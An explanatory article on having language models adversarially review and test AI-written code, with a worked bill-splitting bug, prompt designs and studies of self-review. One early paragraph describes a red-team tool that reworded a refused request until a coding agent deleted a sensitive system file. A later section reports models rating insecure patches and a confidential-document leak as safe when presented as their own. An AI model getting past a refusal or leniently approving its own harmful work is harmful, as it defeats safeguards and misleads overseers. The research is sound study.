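# Asking AI models to break AI-written code: adversarial review and testing in the manner of quality assurance

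## What it means to ask a model to break code

Adversarial review and testing of AI-written code means telling a language model to try to break a program the way a quality assurance engineer would. The model can be the one that wrote the program or a different one. It may read the code and list suspected faults, write tests meant to make the code fail, or run the program and use it as a customer would. It looks for bugs that a person or a model introduced by accident.

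The word "adversarial" also covers a different practice, red-teaming a coding agent. A coding agent is a model that can edit files and run commands by itself, and a red team tries to get it to carry out harmful requests. Microsoft Research's *RedCodeAgent* automates such attacks. In one case, the target agent at first refused to delete a sensitive system file, so RedCodeAgent reworded the request until the agent complied. The attack counted as a success because the agent's code worked and the file was gone. In adversarial review, the request is harmless and the reviewer checks whether the code does what the person wanted.

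### Why a quality assurance engineer wants the program to fail

The United States had about 201,700 software quality assurance analysts and testers and about 1.7 million developers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Developers work out what users need and build it. Analysts and testers plan tests, run them by hand or with automated tools, explore the software, and write up the defects they find. O*NET OnLine's *Software Quality Assurance Analysts and Testers* lists "Quality Assurance Engineer" among the job titles for this work.

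In everyday usage, "quality assurance" includes testing, but specialists use the term more narrowly. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), separates quality assurance, which improves the process of making software, from testing, which looks for defects in the product. By that definition, a model that attacks code is doing testing.

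The classic statement of the aim comes from "The Psychology of Testing," a chapter of Glenford Myers's *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979: "Testing is the process of executing a program with the intent of finding errors." Myers rejects as "upside-down" the idea that testing shows a program to work. He argues that someone who sets out to show that a program is correct will drift, without noticing, toward inputs it handles correctly, while someone who assumes it contains errors will choose inputs more likely to expose them. In the third edition, Myers (2012) therefore counts a test case as successful when it makes the program fail.

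Myers also thought that programmers should avoid testing their own programs. He argued that they do not really want to find their own errors, and that a programmer who misunderstood the requirements will probably carry the same misunderstanding into the tests. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2019) makes a similar point about confirmation bias, and lists "professional pessimism" among the traits of a good tester. ISTQB grants, however, that developers can efficiently find many defects in their own code because they know it well, and Myers would leave the debugging to the original programmer.

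It is unclear how much of this applies to a language model. The remark about what programmers want concerns human motives, and a model may have no equivalent. The remark about misunderstanding applies more easily, since a model that misread the requirements while writing the code may misread them again while testing it. Myers believed that changing people's goal changes what they find, but only an experiment can show whether telling a model to assume that the code is broken does the same.

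### A bill that loses a cent

Consider a function that divides a restaurant bill among n diners, working in whole cents:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, n):
    return [round(total_cents / n)] * n
```

The code's specification, the statement of what it should do, requires the shares to add up to the total and to differ by at most one cent. The code divides the total by n, rounds to the nearest cent and returns n copies of the result.

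A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with what it should be. For a bill of 90 cents and three diners, written (90, 3), the function returns 30, 30, 30 and the test passes. For (100, 3) it returns 33, 33, 33, which adds up to one cent too little. For (200, 3) it returns 67, 67, 67, which adds up to one cent too much. The function is right only when n divides the total exactly, which for three diners means one total in three. The error can also be larger than a cent. With a bill of 50 cents and a hundred diners, Python rounds each share from 0.5 down to zero, which leaves the whole bill unpaid.

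An author who wanted to see the function work could easily have picked (90, 3), because anyone can work out the answer in their head. But the input is easy because 90 divides evenly by 3, which also hides the bug. In ISTQB's terms, a person makes an error, the error leaves a defect in the code, and the defect may cause a failure when the code runs. The rounding in `split_bill` is a defect even when the input is (90, 3), but it causes no failure until somebody tries a total that does not divide evenly.

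Calling 33, 33, 33 a failure requires a test oracle, which *Testing*, a set of course slides from Old Dominion University, defines as the process, person or program that determines whether a test's output is correct. An oracle can be as simple as a list of expected shares worked out beforehand. Myers insisted on working out the expected results before the test because a plausible wrong result will otherwise pass for a right one. Three equal shares of 33 cents could pass in this way because they look plausible.

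An oracle can also be a property, a condition that must hold for every valid input, such as "the shares add up to the total." A program can check this on thousands of bills for which nobody has worked out the shares. "The shares differ by at most one cent" also comes straight from the specification, but a tester that checked only this property would never find the bug, because the broken function always returns equal shares. Much real software has no short condition of either kind to check against, a difficulty that researchers call the oracle problem.

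### Three ways to attack the function

The author model is the model that wrote `split_bill`. A reviewer is a model that reads the code and describes suspected faults in words, and each fault it reports is called a finding. A competent reviewer, given the function and its specification, would notice that the code rounds once for everybody and never hands out the leftover cents. Its finding might be that the shares will not add up to the total when n does not divide the total evenly. The reviewer has not run the code, so at this stage the finding is an argument about it. The same reviewer could write just as fluently that the shares may differ by more than one cent, which would be a false alarm, a finding that describes no real fault.

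A tester is a model that writes tests or inputs meant to make the code fail. For this function one line is enough:

```python
assert sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100
```

The sum is 99, the assertion fails, and anyone can rerun the line and get the same result. This is better evidence than the reviewer's sentence, but the tester can be wrong as well. If its test had required the exact list 33, 33, 34, the broken function would have failed, but so would a correct function that returns 34, 33, 33, because the specification leaves open who pays the extra cent. A failing test proves a fault only if its expected result follows from the specification.

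The third attacker uses the program without looking at its code. If the function sits behind a web page, a model that controls a browser can enter a bill of 1.00 and three people, read three shares of 0.33 off the screen, and add them up. It could also find faults outside `split_bill`, such as a form that turns 1.00 into one cent. But it will notice the missing cent only if it thinks to add up the shares, and even then it cannot tell which line of code caused the error.

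### From suspicion to repair

All three attacks fit into one chain of steps: suspect a fault, demonstrate it, report it, repair it, and check again. For the bill, the suspicion is that uneven totals go wrong. Running (100, 3) demonstrates it. A useful report gives the input, the shares that came out, and the part of the specification that they violate. In most teams it takes the form of a comment on a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that its author submits for review before merging it. Then somebody, usually the author model, repairs the function, for instance like this:

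```python
def split_bill(total_cents, n):
    share, extra = divmod(total_cents, n)
    return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (n - extra)
```

The function now divides without rounding and gives one extra cent each to as many diners as there are leftover cents. For (100, 3), the shares are 34, 33, 33.

ISTQB describes nearly the same sequence for human teams: reproduce the failure, find the defect behind it, fix the defect, then test again. It divides the last step into confirmation testing, which checks that the fix solved the problem and is preferably done by the same person who ran the original test, and regression testing, which checks that the fix has broken nothing else. The example shows why both are necessary. A hasty repair might give all the leftover cents to the first diner. That repair passes both existing tests, (90, 3) and (100, 3). For (200, 3), however, it returns 68, 66,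 66, which adds up correctly but violates the second part of the specification, which the original code had never violated.

In one respect, the human procedure may require too little evidence from a model. When a person finds a defect by reading, ISTQB sees no need to reproduce a failure, because the reader has found the defect directly. That is reasonable if the reader is right, but a model can describe a nonexistent fault as confidently as a real one. With models, demonstrating the failure therefore also separates real findings from false alarms before anyone changes the code.

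### How to score an attacker

Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer or tester does. Recall is the share of real faults that it reports, and precision is the share of its reported faults that are real. Suppose a pull request contains eight faults and a reviewer makes ten findings, four of which each describe a different real fault. Recall is then four out of eight, or 50%, and precision is four out of ten, or 40%. The other six findings are false alarms, which a developer has to read before dismissing.

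Recall is hard to measure on real code because nobody knows how many faults there are. One solution is to plant faults deliberately. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small planted fault, and the mutation score of a set of tests is the share of mutants that the tests detect. For example, changing `share + 1` to `share + 2` in the repaired function creates a mutant. The test (90, 3) passes on this mutant because there are no leftover cents to hand out, but the test (100, 3) detects it because the shares become 35, 33 and 33, which add up to 101.

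### From criticising summaries to reviewing pull requests

An early experiment with models as critics dealt mainly with summaries of texts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models on criticisms that people had written, then had the best model criticise summaries, including its own. Human evaluators looked for flaws in the summaries either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms on screen, and found about 50% more with help. In one group of summaries, the writers had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw, which evaluators found 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with help. The evaluators' criticisms were valid about as often with help as without, with the writers judging 71% valid in the assisted group and 73% in the unaided group. People still rated the model's criticisms as substantially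 less helpful than human ones. Buggy code was one motivation for the research, but the researchers ran no experiment on it. OpenAI did so two years later with CriticGPT.

By 2026 the practice was an ordinary part of software work. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, describe agents that comment on pull requests as increasingly common in software development. In July 2026 The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, reported a boom in such tools, including reviewers built into the products that write the code, such as Claude Code and Cursor. By GitHub's own count, relayed by Osmani (2026) in *Agentic Code Review*, its Copilot reviewer has carried out more than 60 million reviews, and more than one in five reviews on the platform involve an agent.

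The most direct figure on models that check their own work comes from a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, which Kerner (2026) reported in November in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 completed the survey, and 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The figure deserves some caution because CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. It also counts respondents and doesn't measure how much code is reviewed this way. A LeadDev article from April reported that 28% used AI tools for code review, up from 17% in 2025, but that came from a different survey with a different question, so the gap between 28% and 47% cannot be read as growth between April and November.

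In the same survey, Kerner reports, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. The 47% therefore does not mean that people have stopped checking the code. But only 14% said that their organisations have clearly defined standards for reviewing such code and apply them consistently, while 42% said that each team decides for itself.

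## How the reviewing model is instructed

A reviewing model gets its instructions in ordinary English, usually a page or less, before the code. Published instructions use some or all of six parts: a role, a goal, a list of failures to look for, a standard of evidence, an output format, and permission to report nothing. People who make a review "adversarial" tend to change several of these parts at once, so it is hard to tell which changes affect the review.

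### The six parts

*Code Review*, a set of notes comparing how four AI agent systems handle code review, reproduces the prompt behind the local `/review` command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert code reviewer, then asks for an overview of the pull request, an analysis of quality and style, suggestions for improvement, and any potential issues or risks. Potential issues and risks come last, and a model could cover most of the list with a pleasant summary.

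An adversarial instruction narrows the reviewing model's goal to finding problems. shipshitdev's *adversarial-review*, a prompt for checking an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, tells the model that its job is to break confidence in the plan. Lecture slides from UT Austin argue that a helpful tone drifts toward approval, so they recommend asking for findings without praise.

The list of failures can be general or specific. UW-Madison DSI's *Guide*, written for a course in which a language model reviews every pull request, lists violations of the specification, unhandled edge cases, security, performance at ten times the scale, and maintainability. Students can also pick a narrower perspective, such as performance, where the question is what happens with 50,000 households and 500 stores. Naming 500 stores gives the model a specific condition whose consequences it can work out,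 which the word "performance" alone does not.

Teams can also write their own lists. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, follows review guidelines in a repository file called `AGENTS.md`. One sample guideline is to verify that an authentication check covers every route into the application. In July 2026 OpenAI gave an example of why such rules help. Renaming a field in a service's response can look like routine cleanup but break programs that depend on the old name. Those programs may not appear in the proposed change, so a reviewer has to learn about them from another source.

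shipshitdev's instructions also set a standard of evidence. For each finding, the model must state what can go wrong, why the plan is vulnerable, how bad the result would be, and what change would reduce the risk. It must not invent files or behaviour, and it must label its inferences. These requirements are stricter than most, but a model can meet them all by writing text, without running anything. A strict standard can also suppress real faults. For example, Greptile, a company that sells AI code review, found that a reviewer had identified bugs and then dropped them.

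The output format determines how a finding can be used. If a finding includes a file name and line number, a program can attach it to the right place in a pull request, but a person has to sort through a paragraph of general worries.

Permission to report nothing matters most when the code is sound. shipshitdev tells the model that approval is a valid outcome and that one strong finding is better than several weak ones. UW-Madison DSI instead asks the model to prefer false alarms to missed faults. That makes sense in its course, because students must judge every finding and explain in writing why they reject the false ones. It makes less sense if the findings go straight to an author model that will change the code in response to all of them, including the false ones.

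### OpenAI's standard review and its adversarial one

*Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, OpenAI's guide for teams that want to run Codex reviews on their own systems, includes a standard review prompt. In it, OpenAI asks the model to act as a reviewer of a change "made by another engineer." The model should look for problems with correctness, performance, security, maintainability or developer experience, and flag only actionable ones that the pull request introduced. It should put severe problems first and mostly leave out trivial ones. OpenAI also warns the model that comments with wrong line numbers will be rejected.

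The guide's GitHub version requires each finding to have a title of at most 80 characters, an explanation, a confidence score between 0 and 1, a priority from 0 to 3, and a location. The model then labels the whole change "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". The list of findings may be empty, in which case the accompanying script posts no inline comments.

This setup lacks two things a reviewer needs when the aim is to break the code. The format has no field for an input that makes the program fail, so the model can submit a complete finding without one. The script also provides the changed files and a few surrounding lines, but no description of what the change is for. A model reviewing `split_bill` might never learn that the shares have to add up to the total, unless it found this somewhere in the repository.

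A team that copies another team's review prompt may not get the same results. The security company Trail of Bits makes *Second Opinion*, a tool that sends code to Codex or Google's Gemini for review. It uses OpenAI's published review prompt, which Trail of Bits describes as "fine-tuned into the model." If that is right, OpenAI trained Codex to respond to the prompt in a particular way, and a model without that training may respond differently.

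OpenAI released the adversarial version on 30 March 2026 as a command in a plugin that lets Claude Code users call Codex. Its announcement, *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code*, describes the command only as "more skeptical" than the standard review. Vaughan (2026), in *codex-plugin-cc*, adds that it challenges design decisions, hidden assumptions and failure modes. The command directs the reviewing model's attention to seven areas: authentication, data loss, rollbacks, race conditions, degraded dependencies, version skew and observability. A race condition is a fault that depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Version skew means parts of a system run incompatible versions, and observability is the ability to see from outside that something has gone wrong.

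Users can also ask the reviewing model to focus on something specific. Vaughan's examples include edge cases in a data migration and the logic that refreshes login tokens.

The standard prompt lists qualities the code should have, while the adversarial command mostly lists ways a running service can fail. The adversarial review also has a wider scope, since the model can object to the whole approach. Switching from the standard review to the adversarial one changes the stance, the scope and the list together, so if the adversarial review finds more problems, the extra skepticism may have contributed little.

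Adversarial instructions may also lead the model to report more problems that don't exist. *Codex Adversarial Review + Double-Check*, a set of instructions for running an adversarial Codex review from another agent, warns that it "hallucinates more than plain review" and adds a step for checking the findings. This is a practitioner's impression, unsupported by measurements, but one would expect this side effect from telling a model to look for reasons to reject code.

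### Thirteen times in a hundred

Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a newsletter post from March 2026, reports an experiment comparing open and specific review requests. In 3,000 trials, five models wrote code for ten common patterns of production failure and then reviewed their own work. The models caught the critical fault about 13% of the time when asked an open question, roughly "any concerns?", and 100% of the time when asked what could break in production.

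One task was to write a function that retries a request when another service is down. The models' code waited one second before the next attempt, then two, then four. Since every client waits for the same intervals, many clients can retry together and overwhelm the service just as it recovers, a problem called a thundering herd. Adding a random amount to each wait fixes it. In open review, the models called the logic sound, and they caught the problem between 4% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. When asked what happens if 1,000 clients use the function at once, they explained the failure and recommended the random wait.

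The scheduler was harder for the models to review. It runs jobs such as a daily email, and the code included a lock to stop two threads from changing the task list at once. The lock works only inside one running copy of the program, so if a company runs two copies, both send the email. In one open review, the model listed five other problems, all real, but called the locking reasonable. Four of the five models never caught the duplicate jobs in open review, and the fifth caught them 8% of the time. All five caught them when the researcher asked about two copies running side by side.

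The third example is the most worrying because the review was wrong about what the code did. The review praised a function for reading the rows of a database table one at a time during an export, but the function loaded the whole table into memory. Given a table of 500 million rows, the models calculated that the function would need about 500 gigabytes of memory and that the process would crash.

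Vagabond Research reports that, across the ten tasks, models were fairly reliable on faults visible in the code, such as wrong logic or missing error handling, and did worse when the cause lay deeper in the surrounding system. No model was best on every task. Opus 4.6 led on thread safety with 99% and came last on the thundering herd problem with 4%. Codex 5.3 led on the thundering herd problem and came last on a task about database connections.

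### What the pointed question supplies

The post concludes that the models knew about these faults all along and failed to mention them. They clearly failed to mention them. Whether they knew depends on what "knowing" means, because the pointed question gives the model much of what a reviewer would otherwise have to find.

For `split_bill`, the equivalent question would be "What happens with 100 cents and three diners?" Any model that can add will notice the missing cent. The hard part is thinking of that bill among all the bills the function splits correctly. The question about 1,000 clients likewise supplies the hypothesis, so the model only has to work out the consequence. The 100% measures only that second step, while the 13% measures both finding the hypothesis and working out its consequence. Vagabond Research grants that a gap of this kind is obvious and finds only its size surprising.

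The pointed questions also contain facts about how people will use the code. A scheduler that runs as a single copy doesn't send duplicate emails, and loading a table of a few thousand rows into memory is fine. Without the number of copies or rows, a reviewer has to guess whether there is a fault, so some of the gap may come from missing information. An engineer could supply it without suspecting any particular bug, by including the expected traffic, the number of running copies and the size of the largest table in the instruction.

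The 100% figure measures recall, so it doesn't show whether the models can tell good code from bad. None of the three examples comes with a sound version, such as a retry function with random waits, a scheduler whose copies share a lock, or an export that really does read the table in pieces. If the models predicted disaster for these too, the pointed question would be leading them to agree that the code is flawed. I doubt that agreement explains the whole result, since the models also gave the correct mechanism and a suitable repair. But these figures aren't enough to calculate the precision of the pointed questions.

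A fairer test would use a checklist written by someone who hadn't seen the code, and apply it unchanged to all ten tasks and to correct versions of them. The list would give the model possible faults to look for without revealing which one is real. The model would presumably do better than 13%, though how much better depends on the list. The seven areas in OpenAI's adversarial command come close to two of the three faults above, since a struggling service is a degraded dependency and two schedulers doing the same job is a kind of race. None of the seven suggests running out of memory, but the question from UW-Madison DSI about ten times the scale does, even though it was not written with database exports in mind.

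A longer list of things to check covers more, but each added item can raise a false alarm. Suppose each item on a ten-item list does so on 5% of sound programs, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm on a sound program is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Vaughan (2026), in *Why Code Review Agents Produce 60% Noise*, relays a finding that specialised review gives a better signal than generic review. He recommends a short list of focus areas and a list of things to ignore, such as formatting that another tool already checks.

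### Whether the role does anything by itself

Many adversarial prompts begin by telling the model to be a hostile quality assurance engineer or something similar. The evidence that this instruction helps on its own is weak. *Code Review* asserts, without giving measurements, that a model's behaviour depends strongly on the role in its prompt, and that reviews are noticeably worse in Hermes, an agent that has no reviewer role. Hermes also lacks a fixed review prompt and an output format, so the missing role is only one of several possible explanations for the worse reviews.

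*Adversarial Review* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a more careful study with the same limitation, a workshop paper by Qiu and Gill. Their procedure, in which three agents disagree in a structured way, reached an 87% pass rate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, against 82% for a rival method with five agents. The two procedures differ in both the number of agents and how the agents interact. The result is some evidence for organised disagreement, but very little for telling one model to be hostile.

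To isolate the effect of the role, an experimenter would need a neutral prompt and a hostile prompt, each in two versions, with and without the same checklist. The experimenter would give all four prompts to the same model with the same code, half of it correct. Someone who didn't know which prompt had produced a finding would decide whether it was real.

The test needs sound programs as well as faulty ones, because a hostile role might make the model search harder or only make it readier to complain. In a hypothetical test with 100 programs of each kind, a reviewer given the neutral role correctly identifies the fault in 40 of the faulty programs and raises a false alarm on 10 of the sound ones. With the hostile role, the figures are 60 and 30. Recall has risen by half, so the hostile role would look like a success if the test used only faulty code. But if each flagged program counts as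 one finding, precision has fallen from 80% to 67%, and the reviewer may be no better at telling faulty programs from sound ones. A checklist can also make a model readier to complain, but it at least gives the model something more to look for.

The same reasoning applies to framing. "This code is correct" and "this code has a bug" both give the reviewer a conclusion before it has read anything. That is useful if the person writing the prompt knows the statement is true. Usually they don't, and they write "there is a bug in here somewhere" to make the model try harder. If they use that sentence for every pull request, it will be false whenever the code is sound. OpenAI's standard prompt avoids the problem by offering both verdicts. shipshitdev tells the model to assume that the plan can fail until the evidence shows otherwise, which requires evidence that the plan is sound without claiming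 that it has a fault. The comparisons above don't measure how much each wording shifts a model's verdicts.

Telling a reviewing model which mistakes are worse is a subtler kind of framing. "I'd rather have a false alarm than a missed bug" is a policy for acting under uncertainty, but a model may respond by changing its estimate of how likely a bug is. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study that separates the estimate from the policy. The reviewer isn't told the policy and reports only the probability that a patch will fail. A second model supplies an independent score, and ordinary code then applies a threshold based on the weight given to each kind of mistake. When both kinds were weighted equally, this arrangement accepted 58% to 68% of patches, depending on the reviewer, and reduced the average loss by 0.073 per issue.

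When wrongly accepting a patch counted as ten times worse than wrongly rejecting one, every variant in the study rejected every patch. Vaughan considers this the right decision given how weak the second model was. It flagged 54.5% of the failing patches and cleared 65% of the good ones, so a clean result from it multiplies the odds of failure by 0.455/0.65, or 0.7. With the ten-to-one weighting, accepting a patch is the better choice only if the odds of failure are below 1 to 10. Going by this score alone, the odds before the review would have to be below 1 to 7, a failure rate of less than one in eight. Telling such a reviewer to be more skeptical would only make it reject more patches, when it needs to get better at recognising bad ones.

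### Two prompts for the restaurant bill

An open prompt for `split_bill` can be very short:

```text
Review this function. Do you have any concerns?
```

This prompt invites the usual review comments. The model might ask for a docstring or point out that zero diners cause a division error. It could well notice the rounding too, since the function is only one line long. But the prompt leaves out the specification, so a reviewer could reasonably decide that the author wanted equal shares.

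A structured prompt might look like this:

```text
Another engineer wrote split_bill(total_cents, n).
Specification: for whole numbers total_cents >= 0 and n >= 1,
it returns n whole-cent shares that add up to total_cents
and differ by at most one cent.
```

Find inputs for which the function violates the specification.
Try at least:
- the smallest values allowed
- one diner, and more diners than there are cents
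- very large totals

For each finding, give the input, the shares returned, and the
condition they violate. Leave out comments on style.
If you find no violation, report none and list what you tried.
```

The list contains boundary cases that a tester could write without seeing the code. The smallest values reveal no fault, since a bill of zero for one diner returns zero. The fault appears when there are more diners than cents. For (2, 3), a two-cent bill split among three diners, the function rounds two thirds of a cent up to one and returns 1, 1, 1, which adds up to three cents.

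The function fails on some very large totals. For a single diner with a bill of 9,007,199,254,740,993 cents, it returns one cent too little, because Python's division produces a floating-point number that cannot represent that value exactly. This violates the specification, but a restaurant bill of 90 trillion dollars is unrealistic, so a team might want to add a sentence about realistic inputs to the prompt before using it on larger programs.

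An experienced tester might well add "totals that n does not divide evenly" to the checklist for a function that divides money. In an experiment, though, that item would lead the model to a particular case, and a success would be little evidence of what the model can find by itself.

Adding "You are a hostile QA engineer and this function is broken" to the prompt gives the model no new input to try. The effect of this sentence is easier to see on the repaired version from the previous section. That version handles all of these cases correctly, including the 90-trillion-dollar one, so the review should return an empty list. A model that believes the function is broken might still object that the first diner always pays the extra cent, which the specification allows.

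## Reviewing in the author's conversation or in a fresh one

Either prompt can go to the author model right after it writes `split_bill`, or to the same model in a new conversation. The code and the instruction are the same in both cases, but in the original conversation the model's input also includes the request and any discussion of rounding, and the function appears as part of the model's own earlier reply.

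A model can review its own code in three ways. It can write the code and assess it in the same response, if the user asked for both. It can write the code and then answer a follow-up question, such as "Is this correct?", later in the same conversation. Or it can review the code in a fresh conversation, where the user pastes the code without the history of how it was written. The code is then part of the user's message, and nothing marks it as the model's own work.

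### How the position of the code changes the verdict

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared these arrangements in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They kept the code or action the same and changed how the conversation presented it. They found that a model tends to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own, and they called this self-attribution bias.

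Two of Khullar and colleagues' four main datasets concern code. The first uses SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote a patch in one attempt and rated its correctness from 0 to 10, and the tests showed whether the patch resolved the issue. For the second dataset, they added fake maintainer comments to the repositories to lure models into writing insecure code, and kept only the patches where this worked. The models then rated the security risk and decided whether to approve the pull request. The other two datasets cover computer use, such as handling phishing emails or deciding whether to forward confidential documents.

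On the SWE-bench patches, the researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half, so random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. The area was 0.99 in the fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn, and 0.89 in the same turn, where the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The ratings therefore misordered about 1 pair in 100 in the fresh context and 11 in 100 in the same turn.

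It is not entirely clear whose ratings produced the 0.99. Khullar and colleagues first report it for models rating their own patches in a fresh context, which would mean that only the framing changed. But the figure they refer to compares GPT-5 rating its own patches with Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's, and a later passage gives 0.99 for ratings of another model's patches. If the number comes only from Claude, part of the fall reflects a change of rater. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the ratings also rose most when a model judged its own patch in its own conversation in comparisons across many pairs of models.

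GPT-5's ratings of its own patches rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones when it reviewed them in the author's conversation. If a team finds that 7 out of 10 is a good approval threshold in a fresh context, then moves the review into the author's conversation to save effort, more incorrect patches will meet the threshold, and the team won't be able to tell from the ratings.

In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the fake maintainer comments. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

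Telling a model who wrote the code made little difference to its risk ratings. When insecure patches appeared in the user's turn, a model's average rating typically differed by less than half a point between prompts that credited the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. Moving the patch to the model's own earlier turn changed the ratings much more. OpenAI's wording, which describes a change as "made by another engineer", is therefore unlikely to substitute for a fresh context, although the researchers tested such labels only on patches in the user's turn.

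Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated harmful code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either.

The bias was often much weaker, or absent, when the researchers placed another model's patch in the conversation as if the rater had written it. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a stored set of faulty patches may therefore see good results and overlook the bias, because the agent wrote none of the patches.

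A commenter on the *Self-Attribution Bias* forum post asked how much of the effect comes from the code appearing twice in the input and how much from the process that led up to it. Repetition cannot explain all of it, because a model that rates a patch in the same turn as writing it has only one copy in its context. The experiments used short exchanges, so they do not show how strong the bias is after the hours of edits and test runs that a coding agent may accumulate.

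### Errors that models correct only for other people

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a similar asymmetry in arithmetic and logic by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. When "1 + 1 is 3" was in the user's message, a model objected and gave the right answer, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model stopped there without correcting it.

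Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot. To calculate it, Tsui divides the share of problems the model gets right after an error of its own by the share it gets right after the same error from the user, then subtracts the result from one. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors by the user but only 28 of the same errors in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. These models had the knowledge to correct the error, since they could do so when it came from the user.

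He traces the gap to training data. Common collections of example answers consist almost entirely of polished replies, which rarely include corrections introduced by words such as "Wait" or "However". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and further training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

These numbers do not predict how much a fresh context will improve code review, partly because Tsui planted most of the errors himself. When he took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, but they still missed about nine in ten. Moving the code to a new conversation removes one obstacle to finding a fault, but the reviewer must still be able to recognize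 it.

Models trained to reason at length had a small or even negative blind spot. This could be compatible with the finding that reasoning does not cure self-attribution bias, because the two experiments tested different abilities. Tsui measured whether a model recovers from errors while it is still working on a problem, and Khullar and colleagues asked models to score finished work. A model could recover well from its errors and still score its finished work too leniently.

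### Thirty artifacts and a withdrawn result

Most teams want a review to list faults, which is more useful than a score out of ten, but the evidence for using a fresh context is weaker for this task. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then had five errors inserted into each, 150 in all. In a calculator of Korean business days, for example, the altered code excluded Sundays but counted Saturdays as working days.

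The same model reviewed every artifact in four ways, with three runs of each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. The reviewer in the first section, with 50% recall and 40% precision, would have an F1 of 44%. F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low, so a reviewer cannot raise it much by reporting every possible problem.

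| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| Same conversation, one review | Full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Fresh context with request | Artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | Full history and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 31.9% |

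Song computed F1 for each review and then averaged, so the F1 columns do not follow exactly from the averages beside them.

The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh context beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run. The revision withdraws most of this. The fresh context came first only in the first run, where its F1 was 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Its leads over a single review in the same conversation (1.5 points, p = 0.26) and over a fresh review with the original request are no longer statistically significant.

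Song excluded one run of the single same-conversation review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so he could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. With that run included, all three leads would have been significant. Excluding it was reasonable, but the result is weak evidence either way because it depends on one doubtful run.

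The fresh review kept its advantage over a second review in the same conversation. Asking the model to review again lowered precision from 26.2% to 21.0% without raising recall, so the second review mostly added false findings. Even the comparison between fresh and same-conversation reviews is imperfect, because the fresh reviewer wrote in English and the same-conversation reviewer in Korean, while the program that matched findings to errors relied partly on Korean keywords.

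*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, also checked whether a fresh context reveals different errors. A fresh review and one in the author's conversation shared 59.9% of their combined findings. Two fresh reviews shared 52.2%, and two reviews in the author's conversation shared 61.8%. Changing the conversation therefore altered the findings no more than running the same review twice did.

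Khullar's large effect and Song's uncertain one may both be real. A prompt that demands a list of faults may make the model look for them, even in its own work, while a request for a score lets it approve the code without checking carefully. If so, reviewing in the author's conversation distorts the model's scores more than it weakens its search for faults. Nobody has tested this directly, but a single experiment could do so by collecting both a score and a list of faults in each kind of conversation.

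### Judging, choosing and accepting

The idea that models favour their own work predates these experiments and began with a different task. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, studied how three models judged summaries of texts. The models could tell their own summaries from those of other models or people more often than chance (self-recognition). They also rated their own summaries higher when human judges saw no difference in quality (self-preference). When the researchers strengthened or weakened self-recognition through further training, self-preference rose or fell with it.

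Later work suggests that self-preference explains less of this than it first seemed. A judge that cannot solve a problem may mistake a wrong answer for a correct one, and it is likely to make that mistake with its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* corrects for this by checking how often the judge also votes for another model's wrong answers. After this correction, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

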